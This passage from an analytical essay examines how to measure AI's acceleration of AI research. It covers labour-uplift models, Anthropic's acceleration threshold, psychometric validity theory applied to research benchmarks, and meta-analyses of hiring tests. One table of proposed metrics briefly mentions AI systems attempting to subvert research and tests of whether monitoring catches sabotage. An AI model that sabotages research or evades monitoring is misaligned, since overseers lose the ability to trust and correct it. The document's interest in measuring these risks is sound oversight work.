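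Kwa first assumes that the new code is as good as the old and uses a formula called a Cobb–Douglas production function:

research output = (code)<sup>*β*</sup> × (other work)<sup>1 − *β*</sup>

Here *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If *β* = 0.5 and researchers do the same amount of other work, producing eight times as much code multiplies research output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

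This estimate hardly depends on how well code can replace other work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers would now spend little time coding, and coding would have to be about 23 times faster to produce eight times the code. The hours saved would go into other work, and the uplift would be about 2.75. If code is a very good replacement, researchers would code nearly all day, coding would need to be only about four times faster, and the uplift would be about 3.1.

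The quality of the code matters more. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the true factor could be from 1.2 to 2.6. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as wordy as before, the real increase is about 4.4-fold and the formula gives an uplift of 2.1. Some of the code may also be barely useful. Kwa mentions METR colleagues who had AI redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. He estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents, not counting any help with other work.

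In the first quarter of 2026, code output per person was already 5.8 times the old level, but in April Anthropic described the acceleration of overall progress due to AI as "well short of" a doubling. The two figures are compatible. Redwood Research assumes that the pace of software improvement is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>, where compute means the chips available for experiments. If eight times the code amounts to a labour uplift of 2.8, software improves about 1.8 times as fast. Redwood Research also assumes that software accounts for two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest, which makes overall progress about 1.5 times as fast.

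### What a doubling of progress would take

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) asks how much labour uplift it would take to double the pace of AI progress. She wrote it after METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in the previous year.

Cotra starts from effective compute, the product of training compute and what she calls compute multipliers, which are improvements in algorithms and design that get more out of the same chips. If training compute doubles in a normal year and software improvements double its usefulness, effective compute grows fourfold. Doubling the pace would fit two such years of progress into one, for sixteenfold growth. If training compute still only doubled, software would have to provide the remaining factor of eight, which is three doublings in a year instead of one, so it would need to improve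 three times as fast. If software normally accounted for two-thirds of progress instead of half, it would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra puts the required speedup in software progress at about 2.5 to 3 times.

Researchers improve software by having ideas and writing code, and they need chips to test the ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the pace of software progress is proportional to the square root of labour times compute. If compute grows as before, making software improve three times as fast requires nine times the labour, and 2.5 times as fast requires about 6.3 times. Because the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are uncertain, Cotra uses a wider range of two to three times for software, which gives a labour uplift of about four to nine times.

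That is enough to start the faster pace but not to sustain it. Researchers find the easy improvements first, and faster research uses them up sooner. The number of human researchers grows no faster than before, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising. Cotra guesses that after several months of faster progress, the uplift may need to be about tenfold, and notes that this is close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff informally report.

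Each assumption makes a large difference. Changing them one at a time, and leaving aside the exhaustion of easy ideas, gives these requirements for doubling overall progress:

| Assumption | Software must improve | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's: labour and compute matter equally, and compute grows as before | 2.5–3 times as fast | 6.3–9 |
| Software supplied only a third of past progress | 4 times as fast | 16 |
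| Growth in training compute also doubles | 2 times as fast | 4 |
| Labour has a weight of 0.7 and experiment compute 0.3 | 2.5–3 times as fast | 3.7–4.8 |
| Labour has a weight of 0.3 and experiment compute 0.7 | 2.5–3 times as fast | 21–39 |
| Experiment compute rises by the same factor as labour | 2.5–3 times as fast | 2.5–3 |
| Extra labour can replace compute only poorly (*ρ* = −0.4) | 2.5–3 times as fast | 11–22 |

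Redwood Research prefers weights of 0.55 and 0.45, which give a required uplift of about 5.3, but finds the other two pairs somewhat plausible. So even if the rest of the model is right, we don't know the required uplift to within a factor of five.

The form of the equation may be wrong too. In a Cobb–Douglas function, enough labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. But if research needs ideas and experiments in fixed proportions, adding more of only one eventually stops helping. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates the limits with a more general formula, in which *ρ* measures how well labour can replace compute. At zero, the formula is Cobb–Douglas, and more negative values mean that replacement is harder. With *ρ* = −0.4, a value that Epoch AI has used, software could never improve more than about six times as fast without extra compute.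 With *ρ* = −1, the limit is twice as fast, so no amount of labour could double overall progress under Cotra's other assumptions. Economists' estimates of *ρ* range from −1.2 to −0.15. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint, which favours the more negative values.

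Experiment compute would also probably grow faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong reason to buy them more chips. If Anthropic did so, AI accounts for less than half of its acceleration, compared with METR's estimate of 80%. A doubling of progress would then imply a much smaller labour uplift than Cotra suggests.

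Anthropic seems to have used a different calculation in April. A staff survey had put the productivity gain from Mythos Preview at about fourfold, and the company wrote that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large, or about fortyfold. Redwood Research found this hard to believe. Its formula implies that a fortyfold labour uplift would make progress more than five times as fast. The survey may have measured something other than labour uplift, which Redwood Research guessed at the time was only about 1.55-fold.

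### Fourteen things to measure

So far, most of these estimates depend on code counts, surveys and assumed exponents. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics that companies, governments or outside groups could track over time. Their own grouping is by how one collects the data, but we can also sort the metrics by the outcome that each captures best:

| What it captures | Proposed metrics |
|---|---|
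| Ability on tests | Scores on AI research tasks; comparisons of people, AI systems and mixed teams on such tasks |
| Work handed to AI | AI's role in high-stakes decisions; lists of actions that AI systems may take with or without approval; how compute is divided among activities |
| Time saved | Staff surveys of AI use and productivity; software that tracks how researchers spend their time |
| Labour uplift | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; compute's share of research spending |
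| Research acceleration | Yearly reduction in the compute needed for a given level of performance |
| Human oversight | Tests of whether monitoring catches sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; defects in AI-generated work; real attempts by AI systems to subvert research |

The metrics in the first row are themselves predictors, so a benchmark's agreement with them would not show that the benchmark predicts automation. The last row is about whether people can still supervise the research, though the defect rate would also help correct the other measures. For example, if AI writes twice as much code as before but half of it needs repair, the extra code is worth much less than it seems.

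The fourteen metrics do not include the share of code that AI writes. Tracking how researchers spend their time would be more informative, because a shift from writing experiments to directing agents and reading their output would be strong evidence that the work had changed. However, Chan and colleagues warn that a shift in company priorities could also change how researchers spend their time.

Surveys are easy to run but provide weak evidence. When Anthropic used one in its February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) judged that the survey showed little about the level of risk, because of its small sample, its wording and people's poor record at estimating such effects. A researcher may also not report the gain from automating a task if she no longer thinks of the task as part of her job.

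Headcount could rise as AI automates research. If AI can do most of a project but people must still choose its direction, each researcher becomes more valuable, and a laboratory may hire more of them until automation is nearly complete. A stable headcount is therefore poor evidence that little has changed. Compute's share of spending is also an imperfect measure of automation, since it would rise if chips became more expensive.

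Compute efficiency is the only one of the fourteen that measures the pace of progress directly. If reaching a given score takes half as much computation this year as last, efficiency has doubled. But part of such a gain may come from scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. A company that only trained larger models could therefore seem to have invented better methods. Compute efficiency also misses part of progress, because the computation needed to reach 50% on a test may fall each year while the best achievable score stays at 75%.

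### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic defines research acceleration in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026. Zinner explains that a company-wide threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in one year. Normal progress means both what Anthropic would have expected without much help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Because extra staff and chips can also speed up research, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. Under the policy, doubling researchers' productivity is explicitly not the same as doubling the rate of progress. A model that could replace all of the research staff would meet the threshold separately.

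Opinions differ on when Anthropic reached a twofold acceleration. Its August 2026 risk report put the figure below that. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold. Cotra concluded on November 6 that it had.

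On November 10, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

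An expected doubling is a poor criterion for judging benchmarks, although expectations give earlier warning than a new model's results. Anthropic has not said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when, and it had METR withhold the forecasts that Anthropic shared with it.

Even the observed acceleration depends partly on test scores. The main public figure comes from an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. If we used it to check whether benchmarks had predicted the doubling, we would partly be comparing benchmarks with other benchmarks. METR also saw other evidence of acceleration that might avoid this problem, but Anthropic redacted most of it.

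## What validity means and which kind the question needs

Two benchmarks can agree with each other and both be poor guides to how fast a laboratory's research is moving. Psychologists would ask whether the benchmarks are valid, but they have used that word in several ways. From about 1900 to 1950, according to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, validity was a statistic that showed how well test scores predicted a criterion. That was little help with personality tests, for which nobody had a good criterion. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explained a new scheme with four kinds of validity: predictive, concurrent, content and construct. Another kind, face validity, is whether a test looks valid.

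Restricted Architecture MLM, the RE-Bench task in which an agent builds a language model without division, is a good test case for these kinds of validity because it looks so unlike real work.

### Five kinds of validity and one odd task

A test has face validity if it seems at first sight to represent what its makers want to measure (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, *Measuring what Matters*, 2025). The task without division has very little face validity.

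Content validity depends on whether the test items are a fair sample of the work. Cronbach and Meehl say the tester should define the whole range of possible items and then sample from it systematically. For example, a laboratory could draw twenty tasks at random from Epoch AI's list of more than sixty research tasks. METR chose the seven RE-Bench environments for practical reasons, so they are not such a sample. Still, some of what the agent does when the task is left undivided, such as finding out why training diverged, would belong on any list of researchers' work.

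Criterion-related validity comes in two forms, depending on when the tester measures the criterion. A laboratory studies concurrent validity if it gives the task to forty of its engineers and compares their scores with ratings their supervisors wrote the same month. If it instead tests forty agents now and records how much project work each completes over the next year, it is studying predictive validity. Either way, the result is a validity coefficient, *r*, which is 1 if score and criterion rise together along a perfectly straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation.

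Concurrent validity also matters when a test is meant to replace a more laborious one. Cronbach and Meehl's example is a multiple-choice spelling test that replaces dictation. The version of GDPval in which a language model replaces the human expert graders needs the same kind of evidence.

Construct validity concerns what the scores measure. If one agent reaches a lower loss than another, it may better understand what softmax is for, have seen a similar problem in training, or have spent less of its eight hours on runs that were bound to fail. We could not tell from a high *r* which of these explains the difference.

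### Why appearances are a poor guide

Cronbach and Meehl point out that a worker's score on a block test may predict something an employer cares about, even if the employer doesn't care whether the worker can arrange blocks. Similarly, a column of mercury doesn't look like heat, but people first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with how hot things felt. Later they trusted the readings more than their own sense of heat.

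The task without division could predict real work in the same way, even though the model built for it is useless. Perhaps the agents that find a substitute for softmax are also the ones that work out why a new kind of attention fails on long documents.

Realistic tests can also fail to predict. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a real mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. Zhang and colleagues describe MLRC-Bench, in which agents propose and implement new methods for seven machine learning research competitions. Judging the novelty of an idea looks much more like real research than banning division does, but ratings of the methods' novelty had a correlation of −0.06 with how well the methods worked, so they were useless for predicting success. The ratings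 may still have measured novelty accurately.

### A construct and its network

A construct is an attribute, such as anxiety or skill at machine learning research, that we suppose people have and expect to affect their test performance. We cannot observe it directly. Cronbach and Meehl argued that it gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a set of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things we can observe.

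In their invented example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when somebody tells them they have failed an exam. If we only want to predict sweating, that correlation is all we need. But if we say the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition, and we need more results to decide between the two. The scores also correlate 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with another anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career plans. Anxiety explains this pattern better than ambition does.

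METR would have to write down similar predictions for the task without division. Agents with more research skill should score higher on both that task and the GPU programming task, and staff should have to correct fewer of their experiments. Renaming the variables in the starting code should not affect the scores. If it changed them a lot, the scores would probably depend on something other than research skill.

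The correlations can also put rough limits on how much of the variation in scores comes from the construct. Suppose we define research skill as separate from memory, and across many agents, scores on our task correlate at 0.4 with a test of remembering PyTorch's documentation. Squaring 0.4 gives 0.16, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores has nothing to do with research skill, and skill accounts for at most 84%. If the scores also correlate at 0.6 with success at diagnosing failed training runs, skill accounts for perhaps 36% or more. Cronbach and Meehl did this calculation for a test of creativity and warned that the lower limit is tentative, because the two measures being correlated may overlap for some irrelevant reason.

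Their remarks on coaching apply almost unchanged to AI. A test is still a good measure of intellectual ability if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the test score, but a poor one if coaching improves only the score. Training a model on thousands of small optimisation problems may make it more useful on projects, or only better at RE-Bench.

A failed prediction doesn't show what went wrong. If benchmark scores rise but research does not speed up, the benchmark may not measure research skill, or the agents may be skilled but the laboratory may have too few chips. Someone who likes the benchmark can always blame the rest of the theory. Cronbach and Meehl warned test developers that doing so leads to delusion unless they go on to find and test a better theory.

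The method also takes a lot of work. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers followed the recommendation to quantify construct validity with such networks, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* calls for abandoning the networks and evaluating theories by how well they explain things. Machine learning has even fewer established laws about research skill than psychology has about anxiety, so for now any network would be mostly guesses.

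### Too little of the skill, or too much of something else

*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) treats all kinds of validity as evidence about what a test's scores mean. A test is therefore valid only for a particular interpretation of its scores. A good score on our task may be strong evidence that an agent can redesign attention under strange rules, but very weak evidence that it could replace a tenth of a laboratory's staff.

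Messick describes two ways an interpretation of a test score can go wrong. In *construct underrepresentation*, the test leaves out important parts of the construct. The task without division does this if we read its score as a measure of research skill, because METR has already chosen the goal and the metric. In *construct-irrelevant variance*, something outside the construct makes scores differ. It can make a test too hard, as when poor readers fail a history exam because its language is difficult, or too easy, as when a musician already knows the piece in a sight-reading exam.

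Both could happen to an agent. It might design an excellent model but have the whole solution rejected because the checker found a division in a line that only prints progress. Its score would then understate how well it understands attention. If the agent had found a finished solution on the internet, its score would be too high.

What counts as irrelevant depends on the interpretation. If a laboratory only wants to predict success on its projects, and those projects also have rules that agents must follow to the letter, the stray division is useful information. Messick makes the same point about reading skill, which contaminates a measure of subject knowledge but helps to predict performance in a job that requires reading.

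He also warns that supposedly authentic simulations come with contextual clues, and that people may succeed by using clues unrelated to the skill. For example, an evaluator might copy a real project for a test and overlook a code comment that names the file with the bug. Realistic tasks also take so long that a test can include only a few. With 400 hours of specialists' time, an evaluator could time one person on each of fifty eight-hour tasks, or on each of two five-week projects. The projects would show more about how somebody handles a long piece of work, but two of them could hardly represent research in general.

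Messick would therefore want a benchmark's makers to show which parts of research it covers, and to check that agents succeed by using the skill being tested rather than by some other route. He would also want them to examine how companies use the scores. If a score was low only because of a faulty checker, and a company removed a safeguard because of that score, this would count against the validity of using the test to make such decisions.

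Cizek (2015) disagrees with this last part. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, he argues that the meaning of a score and the case for using it are incompatible concerns, and that calling both "validity" has held the field back. For example, RE-Bench could be a good measure of engineering skill even if a company set its safety threshold at the wrong score.

### Does research skill exist?

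Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, argued for a much simpler definition, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They thought other theorists had become preoccupied with correlations and evidence and had neglected what a test measures.

A quantity can correlate with an ability without measuring it. For example, a laboratory's electricity bill may rise almost in step with the ability of its models, because larger training runs raise both. But the bill would also rise if the power company doubled its prices, even if the models had not improved.

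Borsboom and colleagues want validation research to study how the attribute affects the scores. For the task without division, an evaluator could read the agents' logs to see whether the best ones worked out what layer normalisation does before they replaced it. She could then teach some agents about normalisation and see whether their scores rise. Cronbach and Meehl also recommended watching how people work through a test, because this can show, for instance, that students are failing a mathematics test because they misread the questions.

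It's harder to show that research skill exists as a single attribute. Writing GPU code and choosing which idea to test may be largely separate skills. If so, an average over both would be an index, like a cost-of-living index, rather than a measure of one attribute. By this definition it would not be a valid measure of research skill, even if it forecast a laboratory's progress well.

That result is awkward for anyone who has to decide on safeguards, because they need a forecast. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) treats the view of Borsboom and colleagues as complementary to the views that locate validity in interpretations, as does *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism* (Hood, 2009). Borsboom and colleagues describe what has to exist for a test to measure something, and the other approach describes how to justify a conclusion from the scores.

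### Validity as an argument

Freiesleben and Zezulka adopt an approach from Kane (2013), *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*. We first state exactly what we want to conclude from a score, then list the assumptions that would make the conclusion follow. Next we look for evidence for and against each assumption. If some are weak, we settle for a more modest conclusion and repeat the steps. Freiesleben and Zezulka compare the assumptions to the spans of a bridge, because if even one fails, we can't reach the conclusion.

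They break the conclusions that people draw from machine learning benchmarks into smaller steps. Four of these apply to a set of tasks like the one without division:

| Step | Conclusion about the agent | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | It would do as well on new tasks of the same kind | It has not trained on the test tasks, and they are a large enough random sample |
| Extrapolation | It would do well on other research benchmarks | Its results hold up with other goals, data and metrics |
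| Conceptualisation | It is good at machine learning research | The tasks cover the essential parts of research, and the metric rewards doing them well |
| Decision | The laboratory should add safeguards | The threshold reflects the costs of acting too early and too late |

The first step is already weak for RE-Bench, because its seven environments are a small sample. The four premises at the start of this discussion form the same kind of argument, with an added step from the agent's skill to faster research.

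Messick objected to an earlier version of Kane's approach on the grounds that an argument may leave out an assumption that nobody thought of. Kane had listed seven assumptions behind a test that places students in algebra or calculus. Messick noticed that the list did not cover the use of a total score, which lets strength in one algebra skill make up for weakness in another. The average RE-Bench score has the same problem. An agent that scores 2 on GPU programming and 0 on scaling laws has the same average on those two tasks as an agent that scores 1 on both, but a laboratory would want to give them different work.

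### Validity comes to machine learning

Benchmarks became standard in AI partly as a way to avoid grand claims. In the late 1980s, after researchers had promised far more than they delivered, DARPA, the US military's research agency, began to judge them on narrow problems, with public data for building a system and hidden data for testing it. Freiesleben and Zezulka, who recount this history, find it ironic that researchers now use benchmark scores to support claims about general abilities. Raji and colleagues objected to such claims in 2021, arguing that only a well-specified task can be turned faithfully into a benchmark.

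To see how benchmark designers deal with validity, Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers from leading conferences up to 2024 that introduced language model benchmarks. About 78% of the papers defined what they wanted to measure, but the reviewers considered almost half of those definitions contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only constructed ones, such as questions about the beliefs of characters in invented conversations.

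Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers were fairly generous about what counted. Some authors merely suggested that their design captured what users wanted. The closest practice to a check against a criterion was comparing the benchmark with a more realistic setting, which 31.2% of the papers did. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The exact percentages depend on judgment, since two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately, but designers clearly often left readers to assess validity themselves.

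In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested validity directly by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they did not. The BBQ benchmark is supposed to measure social bias, but its accuracy score ranked the models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks.

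Desai and colleagues left out tasks that take more than one exchange, so they did not test agents on anything like RE-Bench. But their results give reason to suspect that a research benchmark may mostly measure general ability. That would undermine the claim that the benchmark measures research skill in particular, though general ability could still predict automation quite well.

Freiesleben and Zezulka use ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, to show how much validity depends on the conclusion drawn from a score. When researchers rebuilt its test set by the original method, models did 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. ImageNet scores are therefore good evidence of which model is better, but poor evidence of how often a model will be right on other images. If research benchmarks behave the same way, they could help a laboratory choose between two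 agents. To forecast automation, the laboratory also needs to know how much of its work the better agent can do.

### When the release number predicts just as well

Whether contrived tasks predict the automation of research is a question of predictive validity. Answering it requires comparing test scores with a later measurement from real laboratories, such as labour uplift or research acceleration. Realistic tasks and agreement between benchmarks may make a prediction more plausible, but they cannot replace that comparison.

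The comparison is hard to make because there are few cases. An employer can test hundreds of applicants for the same job, but a laboratory releases only a few major models. Suppose that four successive models score 10, 30, 50 and 70 on a benchmark, and that labour uplift in the months after each release is 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and 2.0. The validity coefficient is 0.99, but it would also be 0.99 if we replaced the scores with 1, 2, 3 and 4, the order in which the models came out. The benchmark therefore predicts uplift no better than release order does. A more informative test would compare models of the same age with very different scores, to see whether the higher-scoring ones get more work done.

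Now suppose that a fifth model scores 95. A straight line through the first four results predicts an uplift of about 2.3, assuming that scores and uplift are still related in the same way. If the developer trained the fifth model on many similar tasks, it may have learned to do well on such tests without becoming more useful, and the uplift could stay at 2.0. Or the model may have learned to run whole projects, which the benchmark does not measure, and the uplift could be 4. We cannot tell from the old correlation which of these is the case.

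To predict from its scores how useful a new model will be, a laboratory needs to know why higher scores went along with more useful work in earlier models. This is a question of construct validity. The laboratory doesn't yet know whether the same correlation holds for the new model, and Cronbach and Meehl thought that anyone predicting a new situation has to rely on constructs for that reason.

When a proper study of the criterion is impossible, Messick recommended relying more on evidence about what the test measures and how relevant that is to the criterion. Two of the obstacles he mentioned, small samples and contaminated criteria, are present in laboratories. For the fifth model, an evaluator could write new tasks that require the same skills in an unfamiliar form and read the logs to see how the model solves them. If its score fell from 95 to 60 on new tasks that were no harder for people,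 she would have good reason not to believe the forecast of 2.3.

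## What work-sample and job-knowledge tests predict about people

Psychologists have compared hiring tests with job performance since the first decade of the twentieth century, and they now have results for thousands of workers. Two kinds of test resemble AI benchmarks most closely. In a work-sample test, the applicant does part of the job, such as repairing a series of defective electric motors, under standard conditions. In a job-knowledge test, the applicant answers questions about the job, such as which tool to use to cut a particular metal.

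Both tests predict job performance, but less well than psychologists believed in the 1990s. The usual estimate of the validity coefficient has fallen from 0.54 to 0.33 for work samples and from 0.48 to 0.40 for job knowledge. Much of the fall came after mistakes were found in how researchers had chosen and corrected the evidence.

### Testing mechanics

Suppose a factory wants to know whether a repair test would help it hire mechanics. Experienced mechanics choose the faults, set a time limit and write a marking scheme. The factory gives the test to 200 applicants and hires 50 of them without looking at the scores. Six months later, supervisors who have never seen the scores rate each new mechanic's work. The factory then calculates the validity coefficient, which is the correlation between the scores and the ratings.

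Few employers want to pay for a test and then ignore the scores when hiring, so most test their current employees and compare the scores with current job ratings. This is much quicker, but it measures concurrent validity, which is how well scores agree with present performance. Employees may also differ from applicants, because they have practised the job and the weakest may have left. *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity* (Roth, Bobko and McFarland, 2005) combined 54 studies, only one of which tested applicants. The 0.33 for work samples is therefore almost entirely evidence of concurrent validity, and there is very little direct evidence of how well work samples predict later performance.

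Most validation studies are also small, usually with 40 to 70 employees, according to *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998). If the true correlation is 0.33, chance alone will make the results of 50-person studies vary, with about 95% finding a correlation between 0.06 and 0.56. For decades, psychologists thought such differences meant that a test's validity depended on subtle details of each workplace. In the late 1970s, researchers found that chance and measurement problems explained most of the differences, and they began to pool studies in meta-analyses, which average the results and usually give larger studies more weight.

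### Samples and signs

In 1968, the psychologists Wernimont and Campbell argued that employers should test samples of behaviour rather than signs of traits. If an employer is hiring someone to repair motors, a puzzle test is a sign. The employer infers from the score that an applicant reasons well, and then that someone who reasons well will repair motors well. Either inference could be wrong. With a repair test, the employer doesn't have to infer a trait, because the applicant does the same kind of work as the job requires. According to the National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991), Wernimont and Campbell called the usual combination of validation studies with tests of traits an "unfortunate marriage".

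Their principle was that past performance is the best predictor of future performance. They therefore thought an employer should first search an applicant's work history for examples of the behaviour the job requires, and set up a work sample or simulation only if there are none.

Schmidt and Hunter describe a hiring method that follows this principle. Applicants write about their past achievements, and assessors score those achievements against examples that mark points on a scale. Its estimated validity was 0.45, lower than the estimate for work samples at the time.

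The argument for work samples doesn't establish how large a sample has to be. A mechanic who repairs three motors in a quiet room has shown that she can do part of the job, but not how well she works when a customer describes the fault wrongly or when she reaches the fortieth motor of the week.

### When supervisors disagree

The average correlation in the 54 work-sample studies was only 0.26. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports an average of 0.31 across 59 studies of job-knowledge tests. Psychologists adjust such raw correlations upward before publishing a validity estimate, because the ratings contain error.

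Two supervisors who rate the same mechanics often disagree. If their ratings correlate at 0.60, psychologists attribute 60% of the variance in one supervisor's ratings to real differences in performance, and the other 40% to error. Even a perfect test could then correlate with the ratings at only √0.60, or about 0.77. To estimate how well a test predicts performance itself, we divide by that figure:

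corrected *r* = *r* / √(reliability of the ratings)

For job knowledge, this correction gives 0.31 / 0.77 = 0.40. Roth and colleagues assumed a reliability of 0.60 for supervisors' ratings and 0.80 for objective measures of performance, which raised their average correlation from 0.26 to 0.33.

The result depends on the reliability we assume. Some meta-analyses use 0.52 instead of 0.60, which would raise the job-knowledge estimate to 0.43. Supervisors also agree less about complex jobs, where the average correlation between raters is 0.48. If that value applied to all the job-knowledge studies, the estimate would be 0.45.

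The correction also does not remove errors that supervisors share, and these contaminate the ratings as a measure of performance. If two supervisors both favour talkative mechanics, their ratings will agree, and the formula will count the favouritism as real performance.

### When the employer has already chosen

A second correction adjusts for range restriction. A university can compare entrance-exam scores with later grades only for the students it admitted. If it admitted people with high scores, those scores vary little and can account for only a little of the difference in grades. The correlation would probably be higher among all applicants.

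Suppose test scores and performance correlate at 0.30 among the factory's mechanics, and applicants' scores are spread 1.5 times as widely as the mechanics'. We can scale the mechanics' performance to have a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 1. The part of performance that scores predict then has a standard deviation of 0.30 and a variance, which is the standard deviation squared, of 0.09. The remaining variance in performance is 0.91.

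Among all applicants, the predictable part of performance is spread 1.5 times as widely, so its standard deviation is 0.45 and its variance is about 0.20. The unpredictable part still has a variance of 0.91, so the total variance is about 1.11 and the standard deviation of performance is about 1.055. The correlation among applicants is therefore 0.45 / 1.055, or about 0.43.

The general formula is

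*r*<sub>c</sub> = *ur* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1))

where *r* is the correlation among the people hired, *r*<sub>c</sub> is the estimate for all applicants, and *u* is the applicants' spread of scores divided by the spread among those hired. It requires that scores and performance have the same relation across the whole range, and that the employer chose people by their scores on this test.

The second condition often fails, which is Sackett and colleagues' objection. If the factory hired the half of its applicants with the highest test scores, the spread of scores among those hired would be 60% of the spread among all applicants, so *u* would be 1.67. But if it hired the half with the highest interview ratings, and those ratings correlated with test scores at 0.5, the figure would be 92%, and the correction would raise the correlation by less than a tenth.

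Normally, only studies of applicants can provide a figure for *u*, because studies of current employees have no scores for the applicants who were rejected. Researchers therefore took *u* from the few studies that had it and applied it to all the others. For example, one European meta-analysis of general mental ability tests, which measure reasoning and learning ability, had figures for 20 of its 120 studies. These averaged 1.61, and correcting every study by that amount raised the estimated validity from 0.40 to 0.62. But 78% of the studies had tested current employees, who had probably been hired in some other way.

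### How 0.54 became 0.33

Sackett and colleagues revised the estimates for many hiring methods. The changes in four of the best-known were:

| Test | Estimate in 1998 | Average raw correlation in newer review | Newer estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| General mental ability | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

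In SIOP's *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, Sackett calls this the most important paper of his career. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions, replaced work samples as the top-ranked predictor of job performance.

Range restriction, the paper's main subject, largely explains why the estimate for general mental ability fell. The old estimate used a *u* of 1.5, which would mean employers had already hired very selectively with an almost identical test. A later set of 264 similar studies gave only 1.06. But the estimates for work samples and job knowledge fell because newer reviews used different studies. Schmidt and Hunter had not corrected those two for range restriction, because they lacked the data.

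The 0.54 for work samples came from Hunter and Hunter's *Validity and Utility of Alternative Predictors of Job Performance* (1984), which does not list the studies it used. Sackett and colleagues trace the figure to a 1974 review in which Roth and colleagues found serious faults. The review counted some written tests of knowledge and judgement as work samples. Some of its studies also left out the middle third of workers, which exaggerates a correlation. Dropping the middle third of test scores would turn a true correlation of 0.33 into about 0.39, according to the range-restriction formula.

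The worst problem was that in some studies, the person who rated a worker's performance had also given the work-sample test or knew the score. Six such results had an average correlation of 0.69, more than two and a half times the average in the studies that Roth and colleagues accepted. Correcting for unreliable ratings or range restriction changes the work-sample estimate much less. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that a test predicts performance unless the raters did not know the scores.

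Even among the studies that passed these checks, those published up to 1982 had an average raw correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.25 for later ones. Correcting for unreliable ratings raised these averages to 0.40 and 0.31. The earlier and later studies may have covered different jobs or used different tests, so we can't conclude that work samples have become less valid.

The old figure for job knowledge rested on a 1972 technical report about jobs in the petroleum industry. Sackett and colleagues replaced it with a broader meta-analysis from 1993. Its estimate was 0.62, higher than the old one, because its researchers had assumed, with no supporting data, that every employer hired the top half of applicants by test score. Without that assumption, the estimate is 0.40.

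### The dispute over current employees

*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) challenged the advice not to correct studies of current employees for range restriction. Roth also led the meta-analysis of work samples, which did not make this correction, but only because it lacked the information to do so. Saying that the correction would be small is a stronger claim than saying that there is too little information to make it.

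Critics pointed out that most of the new estimates were the old ones with the correction removed. Removing it is equivalent to setting *u* to 1, even though the value of *u* is missing. If employers had used interviews or school records that also screened for the tested skill, the true validity for applicants would be higher than the new estimates.

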